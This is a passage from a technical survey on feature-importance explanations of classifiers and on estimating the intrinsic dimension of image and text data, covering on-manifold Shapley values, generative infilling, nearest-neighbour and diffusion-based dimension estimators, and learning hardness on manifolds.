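Even without manipulation, a classifier's behaviour on strange inputs may reveal little about what it has learned. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a decision, a program replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in this training. The model's output on the placeholder depends largely on its initial weights and training settings, so the explanation does too. Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word did change this model's output, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

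Their solution is to train the classifier on unrealistic inputs too, by adding a copy of each text with 50% to 95% of its words or word pieces removed. This lowered test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Retraining also made small explanations harder to find on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When a search kept only 5% to 50% of the text, the normally trained model's confidence in its decision did not fall on average, while the retrained model's fell by about 15 points. The small sets found for the normal model therefore depended heavily on its behaviour on incomplete texts. The other datasets showed no large change of this kind. Retraining also produces a different model, so explaining that model doesn't help someone who has to audit a classifier already in use.

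Another approach is to restrict the completions. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, do this for Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a quantity v(S) when the feature joins the set S, taken over all orders in which the features can join. The usual method pastes the values of x on S into another data point x′ and averages the classifier's output f over these hybrids. The on-manifold version averages over real data that agree with x on S:

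v(S) = E[f(x′) | x′_S = x_S].

Suppose photographs with both a boat and water are as common as photographs with neither. For the water detector, pasting gives the water a value of 0.5 and the boat a value of 0. The on-manifold method gives each 0.25, and it gives the same values for a true boat detector.

This insensitivity helps expose a bias that someone is trying to hide. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it so that changing only the entry for sex had little effect. The original and adjusted networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. Sex had an off-manifold Shapley value of zero in the adjusted network, but the on-manifold values were similar for both networks.

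Pasting can also give wrong answers when nobody is cheating. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In a normal point, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1, while in an outlier the first five are close to the opposite value from the rest. A detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the highest values. The off-manifold explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The off-manifold explanations did worse because pasting part of one normal point into another can create an outlier. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data, but nobody knows it for photographs.

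On-manifold values for real data have to be learned. One method trains a generative model to complete partial inputs, and another trains a network to predict the classifier's output directly from a partial input. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0448 for pasting, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0121 for direct prediction. By construction, the exact on-manifold values have the lowest error, so the error measures how closely a method approximates them, not whether they are the right thing to compute. Direct prediction also needs about a tenth as many runs of the classifier, but it requires training a new predictor for each classifier.

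Anders and colleagues propose a similar remedy for gradients. They project the gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold, which gives the same explanation for any two classifiers that agree on the data. For two simple datasets, they estimated the tangent space from neighbouring images. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the neighbours were too far apart, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Training took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

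### Filling in the missing parts

Generative infilling applies the same idea to parts of an image. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel a probability of being kept and draws random masks from these probabilities. A generative network fills in the removed pixels with plausible content, and gradient descent adjusts the probabilities so that keeping a few pixels preserves the classifier's decision. Explaining one image takes about a minute on a single graphics processor.

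Chang and colleagues measured how much of the highlighted area lay outside a box around the object in 1,971 ImageNet photographs. Filling the gaps with their best generative network scored better than filling them with average colours, blur or noise. But the measure assumes that the classifier relies on the object, so an accurate map for the faulty boat detector would highlight the water and score badly.

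A second test, on 1,533 photographs, replaced the highlighted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. Explanations made with generative infilling again needed fewer pixels replaced to lower the score than those made with blur or noise. The test replaced pixels using the study's best generative network, which may have favoured explanations made with that network, but two simpler infilling methods also beat blur and noise.

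In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added a generative network to three existing explanation methods. By their measures, all three methods became more accurate and less sensitive to settings, both on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generative methods over-regularise the images they fill in. It instead uses knockoffs, artificial variables that imitate the correlations among the real ones.

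Infilling did badly for text. Hase and colleagues removed random parts of sentences in five ways and measured how much accuracy two language models lost. Averaging over words suggested by a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best alternative, which was either inserting a placeholder or telling the network to ignore the missing words. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the network. Accuracy could also fall because a generator filling in half of a film review may write a different opinion, in which case the classifier would be right to change its decision.

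### What a model computes and what it relies on

These methods answer two different questions: how the model's output depends on each feature for any possible input, and which features determine its decisions on the inputs it will receive.

| Method | Inputs it considers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set, all completions | every input that agrees with x on the set | what the model computes |
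| δ-relevant set, uniform completions | random completions, mostly off-manifold | what it computes on average |
| Gradient | small changes to x in all n directions | what it computes near x |
| LIME and off-manifold Shapley values | altered copies and hybrids | what it computes on those copies |
| Projected gradient | small changes along the manifold | what it relies on near x |
| On-manifold Shapley values | data that agree with x on a set | what it relies on |
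| Generative infilling | a generator's completions | what it relies on, if the generator is accurate |

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold Shapley values depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by off-manifold values than by on-manifold ones. For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, since a feature's off-manifold value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to the average. Still, an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision needs to know how much changing each feature would change the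 score.

In their second experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. On-manifold values recovered more of the 40 genes than off-manifold values did, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and the on-manifold method spread the credit across the rest. But this spreading can also give credit to a feature that is not an input to the model. Body mass index, for example, received some of the credit in a mortality model that did not include it, because it correlates with features the model does use.

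No method can satisfy both sides completely. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a 2026 paper, requires that two models get identical attributions if they agree wherever data can occur. Chen and colleagues discuss an opposing condition, that a feature the model doesn't use gets zero. If boats and water always occur together, the first condition requires the same attributions for the boat detector and the water detector. The second gives the boat zero in the water detector and the water zero in the boat detector, so under both conditions, both features get zero in both detectors. But Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is 0.5 here, so they can't both be zero.

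Other recent work also favours explanations that stay within the data distribution. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) counts an attribution as valid only if the data distribution supports it, and allows no synthetic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on off-manifold inputs as extrapolation, because the model was never trained on them, but adds that on-manifold methods need a second model that also has to be validated. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) likewise warns that methods based on conditional distributions inherit the errors of the model that estimates them.

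Restricting explanations to realistic inputs can also take much more computation. For a linear model, computing a feature's off-manifold Shapley value takes one subtraction and one multiplication. For the same model, Chen and colleagues' exact on-manifold method takes about n³2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of features, even if the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Most of this work can be reused for other inputs, and sampling gives an approximation.

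The boat example supports a position between the two sides. Photographs of boats away from water would expose the fault, so random pixels are unnecessary. If 43 numbers describe an object, 43 describe a background and three give the object's position and size, then 89 numbers describe every combination of the two. This is still far fewer than the 150,528 values in the photograph, so the arguments from low dimension could apply to this wider family too. Explaining the classifier on this family would be harder, since doubling the dimension roughly squares the number of points in an ε-net. Such an explanation could reveal that the classifier relies on water, but it would still miss any fault that appears only on inputs outside the family, such as most adversarial patches.

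## How low the dimension of image and text data is, and how well it is known

The arguments from low dimension have so far relied on one set of estimates, the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues published for ImageNet. They calculated these estimates with a formula based on the distances between images, and other methods give very different numbers for the same images. For text, researchers have used "intrinsic dimension" to refer to several different quantities.

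### Dimension from distances

Doubling the radius around a point on a d-dimensional manifold multiplies the number of data points within it by about 2ᵈ, just as halving the box width in box-counting multiplies the number of boxes needed. In 2004, Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel used this scaling to build a maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the d that makes the observed distances most probable.

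The calculation starts with one data point x and its q nearest neighbours, at distances T₁ to T_q in increasing order. Suppose the data are equally dense throughout this neighbourhood. Each of the q − 1 nearer neighbours then lies within half of the distance T_q with probability (1/2)ᵈ, and within a fraction u of it with probability uᵈ. From this, Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, derive the estimator. The logarithm of T_q/T_j has an expected average of 1/d, so the estimate is one divided by the average that the data show:

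d̂(x) = [ (1/(q − 1)) · Σ ln(T_q/T_j) ]⁻¹, where j runs from 1 to q − 1.

For example, suppose the four nearest neighbours of a photograph are at distances 4, 6, 9 and 10. The logarithms of 10/4, 10/6 and 10/9 are 0.92, 0.51 and 0.11. Their average is 0.51, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal, about 2. If the distances are 9.3, 9.6, 9.9 and 10, the average is 0.041 and the estimate is 24. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbours are all almost equally far away, so the estimate depends on small differences between large distances.

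Three ratios are too few for a reliable estimate, so Pope and colleagues average the logarithms over all data points before inverting, a correction that David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2005. The formula doesn't include the number of pixels. Schulte and Rügamer generated data with 50 true dimensions and found that placing them in a larger space hardly changed the estimate.

### Seven collections of images

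Pope and colleagues made the first broad measurement of this kind, on seven standard datasets. The table gives their estimates for four choices of q. The last column is a rescaling of those estimates, which the next paragraph explains.

| Collection | q = 3 | q = 5 | q = 10 | q = 20 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14–15 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 | 18–20 |
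| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 | 22–25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 | 18–27 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 | 26–28 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 | 38–44 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 | 45–52 |

Most of the estimates nearly double between q = 3 and q = 20. They should not depend on q if the data fit the model behind the formula, because the average logarithm would then be 1/d for every q. Much of the rise follows the ratio (q − 2)/(q − 1), which is 1/2 for q = 3 and 18/19 for q = 20, as it would if the sum were divided by q − 2 instead of q − 1. Levina and Bickel suggested this adjustment for estimates at a single point, but it makes the pooled estimate too low. The last column undoes the adjustment, which removes most of the dependence on q. Pope and colleagues don't mention the adjustment, so its use is only an inference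 from their numbers. If the inference is right, their method puts ImageNet at about 50, not between 26 and 43.

All these estimates are still far smaller than the number of values per image, which is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 150,528 for ImageNet. The formula was designed for much simpler shapes than images, so Pope and colleagues tested it on pictures whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers, called latent variables, into a picture, to generate images of basenjis, a breed of dog. They held 118 of the latent variables at zero and chose the other ten at random, so the pictures have at most ten dimensions, although each consists of 49,152 values. As the number of pictures grew, the estimates settled at around 10.

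Estimates for pictures of coffee, also with ten free variables, stayed below 10. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the coffee pictures have fewer than ten dimensions. But the number of free variables is only an upper limit on the dimension, so the estimator could equally be underestimating the dimension of these pictures.

The same test is less reassuring with other numbers of free variables. With 10,000 basenji pictures and q = 20, the estimate was 11.8 for 8 free variables, although those pictures can have a dimension of at most 8. It was 27.9 for 32 free variables, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The estimator cannot distinguish 64 free variables from 128 at this sample size, so an estimate of around 30 is compatible with a much higher dimension. ImageNet has over a million photographs, which should raise the highest dimension the estimator can detect, but nobody has run the test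 at that size with a known high dimension.

Pope and colleagues also shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels and took pairs of classes from each collection. For ImageNet, this lowered the estimates to between about 15 and 22. Part of this drop is probably due to having fewer and less varied images, rather than to the lost detail. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 to begin with, and their lowest estimate also fell, from 13 to 11, when only two of the ten classes remained.

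Other estimators disagree widely. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got 21 with the maximum-likelihood formula at q = 5. TwoNN, which uses only the two nearest neighbours, gave 11, and a method based on paths between neighbouring images gave 7. GeoMLE, which tries to correct for curvature and uneven density, gave 96. TwoNN also gave only 9 for the photographs of CIFAR-100, lower than its estimate of 15 for handwritten digits, which is hard to believe. On the basenji pictures with ten free variables, the TwoNN and GeoMLE estimates were far above 10 and the path method's were far below. This is a good reason to prefer the maximum-likelihood formula at around ten dimensions, but it is little evidence of how accurate the formula is at 50.

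### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this, it learns the score, the direction in which a noisy image's probability increases fastest. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that when the noise is very small, the score at a point near the manifold points toward the manifold, at right angles to its surface.

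This lets us find the dimension by counting directions. Stanczuk and colleagues take an image x, make 4n slightly noisy copies of it, and compute the score at each. Together, the scores should span the n − d directions that lead away from the manifold. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of measuring how far a set of vectors extends in each direction, then gives n − d large values and d small ones. For the photographs of the mug on the turntable, 150,526 values would be large and two would be small.

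The method did well on artificial data. In a space of 100 dimensions, it estimated 11 for a sphere of dimension 10 and 51 for a sphere of dimension 50. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it correctly estimated 1, while a method that looks for flat subspaces estimated 98. It also gave separate estimates of 10 and 31 for two spheres of dimension 10 and 30 in the same dataset.

Diffusion-based estimates of the dimension of handwritten digits are much higher than nearest-neighbour estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of astronomical images, cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour estimate for MNIST is only about 14, even after rescaling. The paper also says that later work found maximum-likelihood estimates for images to be severely too low. Since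 the size of an ε-net grows exponentially with the dimension d, an argument that works at 14 may be useless at 152. A dimension of 152 is also almost a fifth of the 784 pixels, so handwritten digits would be only moderately low-dimensional.

Kiani and colleagues got similar estimates for MNIST from a diffusion model. Their method closely follows an earlier diffusion-based one, so the agreement shows that others can reproduce the result but doesn't confirm it with a different kind of measurement. They also found that, for some datasets, shrinking the images reduced the number of pixels faster than it reduced the estimated dimension. This is limited evidence that the dimension doesn't simply grow with resolution.

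Diffusion-based estimates also depend on researchers' choices. The drop from large to small singular values is clear for a sphere, but for real images researchers have to decide where it is. *Losing dimensions* (2024) uses a rule whose threshold and starting position differ between datasets. The starting position is 100 for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for a collection of church photographs. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) counts independent directions at different noise levels and takes the lowest count, which favours a low estimate. For single images, Stanczuk and colleagues instead report the highest estimate from several starting points, because it was the most accurate in their tests.

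The two kinds of estimate may also describe variation over different ranges of distance, in which case both could be roughly right. The nearest neighbour of a handwritten 9 is usually another person's 9, which differs in slant, size and proportions. A diffusion model at a low noise level responds to much smaller variations, such as the shade of grey along the edge of a stroke.

### One manifold or several

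Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on several separate manifolds with different dimensions, roughly one for each class. A single connected manifold would have the same dimension everywhere. One can gradually reshape any handwritten 2 into any other while keeping it a 2, but reshaping a 2 into an 8 would probably produce shapes along the way that are neither.

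To test whether the classes are separate, Brown and colleagues used generative networks that continuously transform random numbers from one connected region into images. The images such a network can produce also form a connected set, so if the real images come in separate pieces, the network must also produce some images in the gaps. They therefore trained one network per class, with the same total computation as a single network for all classes, and compared image quality using the FID score, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones.

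Training by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST, from 51.2 to 36.8 on a collection of clothing images, and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. When Brown and colleagues divided MNIST at random instead of by class, the score worsened to 23.7, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. But on SVHN, a random division did at least as well as one by class. On CIFAR-100, training by class worsened the score from 145.0 to 209.9, which they attribute to the small number of images per class. The test is indirect, because classes that are connected but very different might also be easier to learn separately.

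They then applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class. For every q they tried, the estimates varied widely between classes in every collection except SVHN. Resampling the data showed that chance doesn't explain the differences. Classes with higher estimates were also harder to classify, so the estimates track something relevant to a network's performance, even if their absolute values are wrong. A single estimate for ImageNet therefore combines a thousand classes, some of which probably have a much higher dimension than others.

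### Why the estimates can be wrong

A figure like 26 or 50 for the dimension of photographs is only meaningful over a range of distances larger than the noise and rounding in the pixel values but smaller than the differences between unrelated photographs. Taken literally, the definition of dimension ignores this range and gives useless answers. A camera sensor adds a little independent noise to every pixel, which spreads the photographs in all n directions, so their dimension is n. But a computer stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so only finitely many photographs are possible, and a finite set has dimension 0.

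In the turntable example, suppose that sensor noise typically changes a photograph by a distance of 5, and turning the mug by one degree changes it by 50. Neighbours at a distance of about 5 differ only by noise, so the estimated dimension at that distance would be close to 150,528. At a distance of 50, it would be 2. But if sliding the lamp along its whole rail changes the photograph by only 20, the estimate at 50 would be closer to 1. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) compare this dependence on distance to a spiral galaxy, which looks like a flat disc from afar but has a three-dimensional core and arms that are almost lines. If we also record how the stars move over time, any estimate from 1 to 4 is defensible.

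A dataset can also have gaps that are large compared with its real variation. Pope and colleagues used a collection of letters in different fonts and applied up to four transformations, such as rotation and scaling. Without transformations, the collection is a finite set of shapes with no continuous variation, so its dimension is 0, but the estimates were between 1.8 and 3.2. With all four transformations, the estimates rose to between 6.1 and 9.4, so the estimator responded correctly to added variation.

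Uneven density also causes errors, because the formula assumes that the data are equally dense around each point. Near-duplicates are an extreme case. In the example with distances of 9.3, 9.6, 9.9 and 10, the estimate was 24, but it drops to 1.3 if the nearest neighbour is instead a near-copy of the photograph at a distance of 1. If one photograph in twenty has such a near-copy and the others are as before, the pooled estimate is 13. The estimate for a collection with many photographs from the same burst or web page could therefore be much too low.

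The most serious problem is that the number of points needed to estimate the dimension grows exponentially with the dimension. Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle made the classic argument for this in 1992, about an older method that counts pairs of points closer than a given distance. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and in d dimensions roughly 10⁻ᵈ of those pairs are closer than a tenth of the dataset's width. If 10ᵈ is larger than N², there are hardly any such pairs to count, so the method cannot establish a dimension above about 2 log₁₀ N, which is 12 for a million photographs.

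The nearest-neighbour formula can give higher values because it doesn't need points that close together. But when the dimension is that high, even the nearest neighbours are far away. If a million points lie evenly in a 43-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically more than 70% of the way to the edge. It would take about 10⁴³ points to find one a tenth of the way out. So if ImageNet has 43 dimensions or more, the estimator's assumptions of even density and little curvature have to hold across most of the dataset, not just in small neighbourhoods.

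Points near the edge of the data cause a further error. They have neighbours mostly on one side, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance and the estimate comes out too low. Few points are near the edge in two dimensions, but in a 43-dimensional ball, 99% of the points are in the outermost tenth of the radius.

Schulte and Rügamer measured the combined effect by drawing 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension. Both the maximum-likelihood estimator and TwoNN underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the error. Pope and colleagues had earlier found a similar underestimate after adding noise of known dimension to CIFAR-10. With 2,560 dimensions of noise, the estimates were only between 136 and 197. They had expected an underestimate because the sample was small and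 the differences between the original images were much larger than those due to noise.

Researchers often treat an estimate as a lower bound and compare only relative values. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even this can fail. Each layer of a typical neural network stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a map can never raise the dimension of the data. Yet the estimated dimension usually rises in the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer found this in image classifiers, even within a single ImageNet class, and in three large language models. Since the true dimension cannot rise, the estimates cannot differ from it by the same amount or factor in every layer. The estimates closely followed the entropy of the data's variance, which is high when the variance is spread evenly over many directions.

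If the estimates are lower bounds, as researchers assume, the highest estimate in any layer is also a lower bound for the original images, because later layers can't have more dimensions than the images do. The pixel-based estimate would then be too low whenever an early layer gives a higher one. Such a rise is compatible with the theorem, since a layer may magnify variations that were too small to affect the distances between the original images, allowing the estimator to detect them.

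Nearly all the known errors at high dimension are underestimates, so the dimension of photographs is probably higher than Pope and colleagues' figures, but these sources don't show how much higher. It is plausibly still far below the number of pixels, because neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other. However, the nearest-neighbour estimates would be low even if the true dimension were not far below the number of pixels.

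### What researchers measure for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Because text has no pixel values, studies of its dimension measure the geometry of these embeddings, and they differ in which embeddings they use.

Tulchinskii and colleagues treat each text as a separate cloud of points. They run a passage of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a language model that gives each token a contextual embedding, which depends on both the token and the words around it. They then estimate the dimension of this cloud by connecting the points with the shortest possible network of lines and recording how its total length grows as more points are included. For N points in d dimensions, the length grows like N^((d−1)/d), so doubling the number of points increases the length by 41%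 if d = 2 and by 85% if d = 9.

The estimates averaged 9.5 for English Wikipedia articles, 9.2 for stories from the website Reddit and 9.6 for answers on Stack Exchange. The maximum-likelihood formula gave about 12 for all three. The first method gave about 9 for most European languages and about 7 for Chinese and Japanese. For Hindi, *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) found 6 to 7 with the same method and 9 to 10 with maximum likelihood. Texts written by language models had a dimension about 1.5 lower than human texts in the same language. This difference was stable enough to help detect generated text, so the estimates reflect a real property of the text.

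The figure of 9 also depends on the model that supplies the embeddings, and smaller models gave somewhat lower values. More importantly, each point here is one token, so the dimension describes how the tokens in a single text differ, whereas the ImageNet figure describes how whole photographs differ from each other. A text of random tokens had the highest dimension and a text that repeats one token the lowest. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nine numbers are enough to pick out one text among all texts. Finding how many are enough would require treating each text as a single point. Schulte and Rügamer do this for 10,000 Wikipedia passages by taking a language model's internal state at the last token, but their results show that such estimates don't track the true dimension.

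Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) instead studied the embeddings before any context comes in, when each token in the vocabulary has one fixed list of numbers. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, they tested whether these lists could be a sample from a smooth manifold. For each token, they counted how many other tokens lie within a radius r of it and plotted the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold without sharp bends, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. A significant change in the slope counts against the manifold hypothesis.

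They also tested a weaker hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows but never to rise. A long ribbon, for example, would fit this hypothesis because it looks like a surface up close and like a line from further away. The table gives their results for four language models. The two columns on the right give the median slope over all tokens, for small radii and then for larger ones.

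| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but passing is not evidence for a manifold, because there may be too little data to detect a change. Robinson and colleagues also point to how much the dimension varies between tokens. In Mistral7B, a quarter of the tokens have a small-radius dimension of 9 or less and another quarter have 220 or more, whereas all tokens on a single connected manifold would have the same dimension. The weaker hypothesis fails for 19 tokens in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B. Several of these tokens are words with more than one meaning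 or grammatical role, such as "affect" and "monitor", which suggests that the irregularities may come from the language itself.

The main weakness of the test is that it only applies at radii below the manifold's reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the embeddings could still lie on a manifold, though one that bends sharply. That would be little better for the arguments about explanations, which also depend on the manifold bending gently.

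Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical sets of tokens, but the median dimension of their embeddings at small radii is 4,096 for Llemma7B, which is the full length of its embeddings, and 48 for Mistral7B. A dimension measured on embeddings therefore depends largely on the model and its training, and cannot be treated as the dimension of English.

Schulte and Rügamer make the more basic objection that a vocabulary is a finite set, so its embeddings have dimension 0. There are infinitely many possible prompts, but they can be listed one by one, so they also have dimension 0, as do the states they produce in every later layer. Stored photographs are finite in number too, but Schulte and Rügamer consider this a side effect of recording, since light and shape vary continuously in the world. There is no such continuum between the words "cat" and "dog". Any positive estimate for text therefore describes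 a smooth surface that someone has imagined through scattered points.

### From coordinates to pixels and tokens

Intrinsic dimension counts coordinates, which are not necessarily the features an explanation selects. For photographs, the two are related near a given image, because if the intrinsic dimension is d, then d well-chosen pixels determine the image among its close neighbours. For a handwritten 9, this set would contain about 14 pixels according to the rescaled nearest-neighbour estimate for MNIST as a whole, but 152, about a fifth of the image, according to the diffusion model estimate.

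If Brown and colleagues are right that classes lie on separate manifolds, the local dimension may be irrelevant to many decisions. Suppose a classifier is correct on all real images. Every realistic image close to a handwritten 2 is then also a 2, so the empty set of pixels is sufficient among those images. A sufficient set only has to exclude completions on other manifolds, such as 3s, 7s and 8s. How many pixels that takes depends on how the manifolds lie relative to each other, which none of the estimators measure, and not on the number of directions in which a 2 can vary.

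The estimates can also miss the variable that a decision depends on, because they use distances that give every pixel the same weight. Suppose a classifier reports whether the car in a photograph is braking. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the brake lights cover ten pixels, or 30 values, each of which changes by 0.5 when the driver brakes. Braking then moves the photograph by a distance of 2.7, while making the whole photograph brighter by 0.05 moves it by 19.4. Those ten pixels explain the classifier's answer, but the state of the brake lights hardly affects which photographs are nearest neighbours, so it may add almost nothing to the estimated dimension.

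For text, coordinates and features aren't linked even locally. The features are the positions in the text, and holding a position fixed means keeping its token, which in Mistral7B fixes all 4,096 numbers of the token's embedding. If the position is free, its token can be any of 32,016, and changing from one to another is a jump rather than a small step along a surface. Points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text, so most of the completions on a smooth surface through the embeddings wouldn't be text.

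Contextual embeddings differ from tokens even more, because they depend on the surrounding text. The word "bank" has a different contextual embedding in a passage about fishing than in one about loans, so holding the embedding fixed also restricts the words around it. A small set of contextual embeddings could therefore determine a model's decision even if no small set of words does. How well a set of tokens determines the decision depends on how many plausible texts contain those tokens in those positions and how many of those texts change the decision, and none of these studies of text counted them.

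## Whether low dimension removes the hard instances

Knowing d exactly would not limit how many completions an input has. The corners of the cube {0,1}ⁿ are a finite set, so their dimension is 0, but there are 2ⁿ of them. The hardness theorems for binary features concern this set. If the data source could produce every binary string of length n, restricting completions to strings it can produce would exclude nothing, and the problem would be just as hard even though d = 0. This is a deduction from the definitions, not a published result.

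A smooth curve can also pass through all the corners, and it has dimension d = 1. This is perhaps closer than scattered points to what people mean by a data manifold. The size of an ε-net is roughly V/εᵈ, where V is the manifold's volume (for a curve, its length). V can be arbitrarily large, so dimension alone doesn't bound the amount of work. For example, a curve through all the corners is at least 2ⁿ − 1 long, so for n = 100 even a coarse net needs about 10³⁰ points.

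### A curve through every quadrant

Kiani and colleagues use a curve of this kind to study how hard it is to learn an unknown network from data on a manifold. An explanation algorithm already has the network, so their theorems are not about explanations, though some of the geometry applies to both problems.

Their curve follows a Gray code, a list of all binary strings of a given length in which each string differs from the previous one in a single bit. For three bits, one Gray code is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each step in the list follows an edge of the cube. Kiani and colleagues connect the midpoints of successive edges with quarter circles of radius 1/2. The resulting curve cuts the corners but still passes through every quadrant, meaning the part of the cube nearest to one corner. Its reach is 1/2.

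A gentler curve, with a larger reach, visits fewer quadrants. To obtain a reach of R, the construction repeats each bit 4R² times, so n features hold only about n/(4R²) different bits. With 784 features, a curve of reach 2 has 49 bits and visits about 6 × 10¹⁴ quadrants, while a curve of reach 5 has seven bits and visits 128. With the 150,528 features of an ImageNet photograph, a curve of reach 10 still has 376 bits and visits about 10¹¹³ quadrants. In general, if the reach grows no faster than n^α for some α below 1/2, the number of quadrants is around 2^(n^(1−2α)).

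The target functions on this curve are parities, which depend only on whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of the bits is odd. A network with one hidden layer can compute them. Kiani and colleagues consider algorithms that learn by asking for averages over the data, each accurate to within a tolerance τ. This model covers most practical methods, including gradient descent. Averages give almost no information about a parity, because a guess that is wrong about even one member of the subset matches the true parity only half of the time. The number of queries such an algorithm needs therefore grows exponentially in a power of n. Kiani and colleagues also rule out every other polynomial-time algorithm, under a cryptographic assumption.

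If the reach grows faster than √n, however, the manifold's volume is at most polynomial in n for a fixed d. The whole cube [0,1]ⁿ then fits inside a ball that is small compared with the reach, so the manifold has no room to fold back on itself. Few manifolds meet this condition. A closed curve or surface inside the cube must somewhere bend at least as sharply as the sphere around the cube, which has radius √n/2, so only pieces with edges, such as a nearly flat sheet, can have a larger reach. The polynomial bound can also be very large. For d = 26 and n = 150,528, it is about 10⁴⁸.

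Other conditions also limit the volume. If the manifold curves like a sphere in every direction, with a fixed minimum curvature, its diameter is bounded and a net needs on the order of 1/εᵈ points. The manifold may also consist of separate pieces, as images of different classes might, provided the number of pieces is at most polynomial in n. In all these cases, polynomially many samples form a net, and interpolating between them is enough to learn the network.

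Kiani and colleagues trained networks to test both cases. For the easy case, they drew random unit vectors from a 10-dimensional subspace and used target networks from a family that is provably hard to learn on Gaussian data. With 1,000 training examples, test error was low for every n they tried, whereas the interpolation argument would require a net of several billion points for that sphere at ε = 0.1. For the hard case, they used the curve of reach 1/2 and random parities. Training succeeded only when n was small, even though the learner was larger than the target and received fresh examples at every step. Using three hidden layers instead of one made no difference.

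They place real images in neither regime and call them heterogeneous and "potentially learnable", since neither theorem covers manifolds whose dimension varies so much. In images of 784 pixels, their diffusion-model estimates range from 66 to 120 for the ten classes of handwritten digits, from 128 to 205 for cursive Japanese characters, and from 125 to 596 for types of clothing. A class with 596 dimensions in 784 pixels is hardly low-dimensional. The estimate for clothing also depends heavily on the resolution. Shrinking the images to 144 pixels, a factor of 5.4, reduced the average dimension by a factor of 7.5.

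### What carries over to explanations

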